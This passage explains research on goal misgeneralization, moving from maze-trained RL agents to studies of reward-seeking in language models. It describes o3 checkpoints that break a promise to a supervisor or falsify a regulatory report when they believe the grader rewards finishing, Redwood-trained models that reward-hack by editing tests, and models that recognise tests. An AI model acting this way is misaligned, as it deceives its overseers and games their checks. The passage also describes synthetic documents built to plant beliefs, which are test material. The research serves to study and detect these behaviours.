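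A training method can also change the mixture of mazes during training. In the methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend, a program estimates the mouse's *regret* in each maze, which is how far its reward falls short of the best possible. The program keeps the mazes with the highest regret and trains the mouse on them again. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so those mazes become more common in its training. One version also edits the mazes it keeps. When its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, it prevented misgeneralization even though the cheese was always in the corner in the original mixture.

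These methods depend on a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the maze with keys and chests, one method used the highest reward the mouse had ever earned in a level as its estimate. The mouse seldom did well by luck where chests were scarce, so the method underestimated the mouse's regret in the very levels that would have corrected it. Ordinary training worked better than this version, but the method did well once the researchers calculated the best reward exactly.

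### The same mouse at different times

When an experimenter tests the mouse can matter as much as the mixture of training levels. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) followed mice through training in a simplified cheese maze, an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. In each training level, the cheese is on a random square with probability α, the *mixing parameter*, and otherwise in the top-left corner.

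With α = 0.6 and a discount factor γ of 0.98, the mouse's behaviour typically stayed the same for long periods and then changed quickly:

| Phase | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on such a path |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese |

A mouse in phase 2 collects the cheese only if the cheese is directly above it, directly to its left, or both above and to the left. This is true of 4,235 of the 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so in a test with random positions, a mouse that always goes to the corner would reach the cheese in 29% of episodes. The mouse never leaves its path to the corner to get the cheese, but the experimenter could easily mistake this result for a weak preference for cheese.

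Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping one of their training runs after 2,000 updates would have produced a corner-seeking mouse, while the same run later produced a cheese-seeking one. During phase 2, the mouse missed the cheese in about 42% of its training episodes. A mouse can thus keep seeking the corner for a long time even when the corner is often the wrong answer. An experimenter can check whether a choice is still changing by saving copies of the network during training and giving each the same two-target test.

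The mixture and the discount factor determine which phases occur. With α = 0 the mouse learns only to go to the corner, and with α = 1 it has no reason to favour the corner. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the mice went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. When γ is higher, wasted steps reduce the return less, so a mouse gains less by replacing its random moves up and left with a direct path to the corner.

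Elliott and colleagues explain the phases as a trade-off between reward and simplicity. They measure the complexity of a policy by its *local learning coefficient*, which is low if many nearby settings of the network's weights perform almost equally well. Their estimates averaged 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2 and 329 in phase 3. For an idealized learner that updates its beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule, they show that a simpler policy with higher regret can win until the number of episodes n satisfies

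n / ln n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

If the complexities differ by 203, as in phases 2 and 3, and the corner-seeking policy loses 0.1 more reward per episode, the learner switches after about 20,000 episodes. If the policy loses only 0.05 more, the learner switches after about 43,000. Rarer exceptions reduce the loss, so they should prolong the corner-seeking phase. Real networks don't learn by Bayes' rule, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely network training corresponds to Bayesian learning. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

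### Rare mazes and traces of earlier phases

Even with the same mixture, some mice never left the earlier phases. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained 105 mice with α = 0.6 and different seeds. Only 35.2% had reached phase 3 after 5,000 updates, rising to 91.4% by the end of training, at about 16,000 updates.

The researchers then removed a few starting positions from the training levels, those with the cheese just below the top-left corner and the mouse on the top row, or the cheese just to the right of the corner and the mouse in the left column. These positions make up fewer than one in a thousand training episodes, but without them only 67% of 100 mice reached phase 3. When the researchers instead removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner, 89% did, which is not significantly different from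 the original result.

Elliott and colleagues singled out these positions because they already affected the network in phase 1, when the mouse rarely earns anything from them. A plausible reason is that a mouse heading up and left ends up in the corner with the cheese right beside it, so one stray step earns the reward. The mouse can't learn from such an accident when the cheese is on the far side of the grid. If this is right, a designer who wants the mouse to abandon the corner should include exceptions both close to it and far away.

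The researchers also looked for traces of phase 2 in mice that had reached phase 3. They estimated the *susceptibility* of each part of the network to each starting position, which is roughly how much more complex that part would become if the position were more common in training. Early in phase 3, there was a separate group of positions that the corner-seeking policy had already handled well. The network seemed to have kept a simple routine for them and added a more complex one for the rest. Later in training, the groups moved closer together, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

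To test whether phase 2 had a lasting effect, the researchers used α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, settings at which 79 mice passed through phase 2 and 25 skipped it. The two groups' susceptibilities differed at the end of training, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared the mice 6,000 updates after each had entered phase 3. The earlier difference apparently came mostly from how long each mouse had spent in phase 3. An experiment that edited the network's activations also failed to support a lasting effect, as its results differed in the opposite direction from the one expected.

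The mouse's old tendency to seek the corner thus disappeared from its behaviour, whereas Brown and Young's agents kept their old preferences. This may be because the later training penalised the mouse's old tendency but not the agents' old preferences. A mouse in the open grid loses reward whenever it runs to the corner and the cheese is elsewhere. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses never meets a blue diamond in the second stage, unless it appears as a distractor, so its preference for blue diamonds doesn't reduce its reward. In latent policy gradients, a distractor adds a term that lowers the value of the distractor's features. An experimenter could test this explanation by comparing agents whose second-stage mazes contain the old goal, unrewarded, with agents whose mazes don't.

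## Choice tests in language models

Elliott and colleagues found out when their mice stopped seeking the corner by testing copies of the network from different stages of training. Højmark and colleagues did something similar with a language model. Their two candidate goals are to do what users or developers want and to do what is rewarded by the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's work. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, the two goals lead to the same answers, just as cheese-seeking and corner-seeking mice took the same path when the cheese was in the corner.

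By this definition, a model is reward-seeking even if it wants the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, but not if it earns high reward without any notion of a grader.

### Stating the conflict in the prompt

The easiest way to offer a language model this choice is to describe the conflict in its prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a research summary by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), gives an example from late in the training of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

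The researchers asked a language model for short Python functions and told it that the grader rewards one coding style while another authority prefers the opposite. They swapped the two preferences in half of the prompts. When they also ordered the model to please one authority above all others, its choices reliably showed which one, so the test could detect a strong preference.

Without that order, both an early and a late copy of o3 leaned towards the grader wherever the conflict appeared in the prompt, but the test couldn't establish which copy leaned further. The early copy leaned further when the conflict was in the system or developer message. When the conflict was in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users was larger in the late copy (69 percentage points, compared with 56 in the early one), but the gap between the grader and OpenAI's leadership was about the same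 in both (48 and 50).

The researchers think the models recognise the test. In one transcript, the late copy worked out that the grader wanted double quotes, wondered if the real test was whether it would put OpenAI first, and submitted single quotes. When the conflict was in the user's message, gpt-5.5, a newer model, favoured the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 over OpenAI's leadership. Those gaps became −5 and −9 when the researchers put a short label hinting at a hidden bug in front of the task.

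This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the o3 copies rarely chose against the grader after openly identifying the test. The late copy was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce its gaps whatever its goals. The researchers distrust the ranking partly because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training, but the prompt results alone are compatible with no growth. A better reason for distrust is that the ranking changes with where the conflict appears in the prompt, which is a problem whichever copy one expects to score higher.

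The models also tended to overlook the conflict, and often just solved the coding problem unless the prompt told them to reason about each authority's preferences. An experimenter could easily mistake this for indifference, just as they could with a mouse that can't see one of the objects.

### The order of the options

A model may favour whichever option comes first in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues randomised the order in their prompt tests, which stops a fixed bias from always helping the same option but doesn't measure the size of the bias. The experimenter can measure it by presenting every pair in both orders, much as one mirrors a maze.

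Suppose a model can write a poem or fix a bug, and it chooses the poem 90% of the time when the poem comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds of these two rates, as for side bias in a maze, gives a choice rate of 71% for the poem. The order of the options affects this model's choices more than their content does.

If the options also have labels such as A and B, the model may tend to pick one letter regardless of which option it labels. The experimenter then needs four versions of each question, to cover both orders of the options with both ways of assigning the letters.

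The experimenter has to vary the order of the statements separately from their content, because swapping the authorities' preferences does not remove an order bias. If the prompt always states the grader's preference first, a model that adopts whichever preference it reads first will side with the grader both before and after the swap, and so will look perfectly reward-seeking.

### Teaching the beliefs through documents

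Højmark and colleagues avoid stating the conflict at all. They use *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model further on invented documents written as if some claim were true. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers describe a world in which the claim holds, for example one where OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores for a certain style.
2. A language model extracts individual facts from the description.
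3. The same language model turns these facts into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, with about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in total.
4. The researchers train the model under test to predict the text of these documents.

At test time, the prompt contains only the task, and the model has to recall its beliefs about the grader. This also helps with implausible claims. A model would probably doubt that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop if it read this in a prompt.

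The documents describe what each authority rewards or prefers, but they never describe an AI system acting on that knowledge. If they did, the model might imitate that behaviour, and its choices would not be evidence of its goals.

For the options, the researchers chose three pairs of Python styles:

- building a list in a single expression (a *list comprehension*) or with an explicit loop
- putting text in double or single quotation marks
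- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program stop at once

Neither style in a pair is the correct one, so the model has little reason to choose one over the other apart from its habits and its beliefs about who wants which style.

The researchers also looked for signs that the models suspected the documents were fake. Automated graders scanned the reasoning in about 80,000 answers, and people checked the most suspicious ones. They found one case, in which a model speculated that the information about grading might be a red herring. A model could have doubts that it doesn't write down, so this is only weak evidence that the models believed the documents.

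### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose the documents describe only the grader, which rewards list comprehensions, and the model starts to write more comprehensions. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users want comprehensions too and be trying to satisfy the users. Højmark and colleagues call this inference *belief transfer*.

A simple model shows the problem. Let b be the log-odds that the model uses comprehensions out of habit. The grader's preference adds g if the grader wants comprehensions and subtracts g if it wants loops, and the users' preference adds or subtracts u in the same way. If the experimenter trains two copies of the model on opposite beliefs about the grader, and each copy assumes that users agree with the grader, their log-odds are

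b + g + u and b − g − u,

which differ by 2(g + u). A model that cares only about the grader (g = 1, u = 0) then gets the same result, 2, as a model that cares only about users (g = 0, u = 1).

If the documents instead put the grader and users in conflict, the log-odds are

b + g − u and b − g + u.

The difference is now 2(g − u), which is 2 for the first model and −2 for the second. The habit b cancels out in both designs, but only the conflict design distinguishes the two goals.

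The researchers encountered belief transfer in their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that an EU regulation required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it used them. Models trained to please other authorities shifted by roughly the same amount, whichever authority the documents described, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between the models.

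### Two copies with the roles swapped

The final method therefore trains each copy on two sets of documents. In one copy, the grader G prefers style f and another authority D prefers the opposite style, ¬f. In the other copy, the roles are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the log-odds gap

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f),

where R is the share of answers in which the copy uses style f, and logit R is its log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Before taking log-odds, the researchers add one imaginary answer of each kind, which keeps the result finite if every real answer has the same style.

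For example, a model might use comprehensions in 90% of answers when the grader wants them and in 60% when the grader wants loops. Both rates are above half because the model tends to use comprehensions anyway. The gap in log-odds is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8, so the grader still influences the model more than the other authority does.

A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities or that both influence it equally. To help distinguish these cases, the researchers included a fictional EU law on code clarity, which they expected to matter little in coding tasks. If EU law has almost no influence on a model, the gap between the grader and EU law reflects almost only the grader's influence.

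The four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) form six pairs. The researchers combined each pair with three styles and two ways of assigning the roles, so they trained 36 copies of each version of o3 that they tested. The three pairs without the grader show whether a model has become more responsive to authorities in general. The researchers also matched the number and total length of the documents for each authority, since otherwise a model might follow one authority because it had read more about it.

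### Models trained to please a known authority

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In every comparison on short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it had been trained to please. The grader-pleasing version, for instance, used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users wanted loops than when the roles were reversed.

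The method partly failed on the other three sets of coding tasks, where the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned towards the grader even more, so the method correctly detected that training had moved the model towards users. The researchers attribute the remaining lean to weak training, and it had shrunk as they added training data. Still, the result suggests that a change in the gap is more reliable than the gap's sign.

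The document training also weakened the preferences it was meant to reveal. In a separate set of conflicts, each version sided with its own authority about 70% of the time before the training and between 37% and 46% of the time after it. The later rate was still about three times the rate for either of the other two authorities.

The models also did not remember both sides of a conflict equally well. After learning that EU law preferred comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership preferred loops, the leadership-pleasing version could almost always name the leadership's preference, but it named EU law's preference correctly only 27% of the time. When trained on the EU documents alone, it answered the EU question correctly every time, so the documents did not cause the errors. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the one it thought the leadership would like. A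 model's goals can therefore affect its answers even when the experimenter is only testing its knowledge.

### The o3 checkpoints

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to all authorities.

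The gap between the grader and users clearly grew in the short Python tasks, but in a set that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, it more likely shrank than grew. The researchers don't know why.

One rival explanation is that later checkpoints recall the documents better. When asked directly, all four checkpoints correctly stated the grader's preference, and they were about equally accurate on the other authorities' preferences. But later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often during the tasks. Among the answers with the longest reasoning in ten of the 14 sets, the share that mentioned an authority's preference rose from about 1% to 11%.

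To control for this, the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly and confused none. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each pair that included the grader. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers in any of those ten sets, and the few that remain may not be typical of the checkpoint.

When the o3 checkpoints mentioned a preference, it was almost always the grader's. This could be a sign of reward-seeking, or coding tasks may bring graders to mind more readily than users or company leaders. In the second case, a model might think only of the grader's preference and assume that users share it, which would reintroduce belief transfer as a possible explanation. The researchers propose setting the grader's preference against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated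 with coding as graders are, but have not yet run this test.

### Keeping a promise

A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against finishing the task. In one copy, the grader rewards finishing at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the roles are reversed. The model then gets a coding task that it can finish only with a restricted tool. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The researchers recorded how often it made the promise and then broke it:

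| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column gives the difference in log odds between the two rates. For the late checkpoint, this is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 ≈ 4.2. For the early one, it is ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) = −0.41 + 1.15 ≈ 0.75. Swapping the roles multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one. With roughly 300 runs behind each rate, sampling error is about ±0.5 for the late gap and ±0.35 for the early one, far too little to explain the difference between the two gaps.

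The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty but that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. An experimenter who saw only this copy might have concluded that the model valued honesty.

The rates are harder to interpret than the gaps. Before any document training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy later trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing, so the change in behaviour came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early checkpoint, the rate fell well below its starting level in both copies. The researchers suspect that the documents made the model think more about promises and honesty because they mention both so often. If this lowered the log-odds by the same amount in both copies, it cancels out of the gap, but the experiment can't show that it did.

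In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, the gap was again small in the early checkpoint and large in the late one. This makes it less likely that the result depends on some detail of the promise task.

### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to *reward-hack*, meaning to get a high score by cheating. The training rewarded any code that passed its tests, and the models learned to edit the tests. Such a model might have learned only this trick, or a more general goal of satisfying the grader.

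In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on list comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the reward-hacking version. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the trick alone is unlikely to explain the rise. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more deeply.

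The 33-point gap in the original model shows that a model can favour the grader without deliberate training in reward hacking. It also means that the cheating does not account for all of the 86 points.

### Doubts about the gap

Each rate comes from a single round of document training. The researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, and the final rates varied by only 4 points. But any two of these rounds shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent rounds would probably vary more.

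The method also required extensive adjustments to the training and the documents before it worked reliably. If it shows no gap in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have had the intended effect, so a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one.

If the documents about the grader are more convincing than those about users, the gap will be too large. The researchers argue that this can't explain a change between checkpoints, since all of them read the same documents, but that holds only if the documents are equally convincing to each checkpoint. The researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed, and the late one gave slightly lower ratings for every authority, with no sign of a special advantage for the grader. They consider this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document it is reading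 may differ from what it absorbs in training.

The results on training come from one run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The method also does not cover every authority that might matter, since a model could care more about OpenAI's published rules for its models than about any of the four authorities tested. The researchers also worry that more capable models may notice that a belief was implanted, in which case the documents would have the same weakness as the prompts.

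### Rooms, prices and competing instructions

Other researchers have offered language models choices without trying to change the models' beliefs. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, built a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. In one room, the letters were about topics the model had said it liked. Those in the other three rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

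Before each session, the model toured all four rooms and read the beginning of every letter, so that its choices could depend on what the letters contained. The researchers shuffled the rooms and the letters to keep position from affecting the results. In some sessions they charged for entry, at 20 coins for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism. With 200 coins, a model could enter its favourite room ten times. In other sessions, it earned coins for entering a room, and it earned the most for entering the room with criticism.

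This setup resembles the weighted doors in the mink experiment, except that the experimenter can also ask a language model what it prefers. In three Claude models from 2025, stated preferences and behaviour were reliably correlated, though more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. The agreement makes it less likely that either measure is pure noise. It can't show that training gave the model a wrong goal, because none of the rooms represents what the designer intended.

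*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests models whose intended goal comes from an instruction. Four models from 2024 managed a simulated stock portfolio and were instructed either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pushed them towards the other goal without telling them to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that a model invests in line with its instructions without pressure, minus the same share under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

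Under a plainly worded order, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The models drifted in both directions, so they don't drift only towards a goal they already favour. Testing one direction couldn't have shown this. The difference in scores may be because the models favoured low emissions over profit, or because the messages for low emissions were more persuasive, but Arike and colleagues can't tell which.

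In another version, the models first had to pursue profits as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the models tended to keep pursuing profits. This trend disappeared when the researchers deleted the conversation history but left the portfolio as it was. A language model may repeat an earlier choice because that choice appears in the conversation, so experimenters who want independent choices should start a new conversation for each one.

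### One cue at a time

A proxy can also be a feature of the prompt that happened to accompany an action in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained language model agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running Python code. In one experiment, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, so the agent could learn to search either when it needed a fact or when it saw the tag.

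To separate the two, the researchers gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the tag. On a set of school-level problems, it searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers alone would hardly have revealed the habit.

The opposite experiment, which put tags suggesting code on the mathematics problems, produced hardly any unnecessary use of Python on similar factual questions. The agents had improved at the factual questions during training but not at the mathematics, so Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent forms such a habit only with a tool it has learned to use well. The meaning of the tag also matters, since putting the code tags on the factual questions raised unnecessary searching by at most 3.5 points.

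This design is simpler than a contrastive belief test because the experimenter can add or remove the tag without retraining the model. However, it works only for cues that can appear in a prompt, and a belief about the grader can influence a model even when the prompt doesn't mention graders.

### Beliefs, preferences and mistakes

A choice reveals a preference only if the model acts on what it believes and wants. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure beliefs and wants separately. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its activations, and the value it placed on each situation from its moves.

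The *belief-action gap* is the expected value a model loses by not choosing the best move according to its own beliefs. If a model assigns a 70% probability to a prize worth 1 being on the left and 30% to its being on the right, going left has an expected value of 0.7 and going right 0.3. If the model goes right, the gap is therefore 0.4. The gap doesn't include the 0.3 difference between going left and getting the prize for certain, because that loss comes from uncertainty about the prize's location rather than a failure to act on beliefs.

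Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the researchers forced the model to move at once and 0.27 when it could reason first. The estimates of its beliefs became less certain after reasoning, so reasoning seems to have made its moves more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. These figures depend on the estimated values, which predicted only 45% of the moves in new situations after reasoning and 29% before it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

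In three of the failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the written reasoning contained an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, usually by several hundred tokens. An experimenter who interrupts a language model in this way can therefore see which option it favors before it states a choice.
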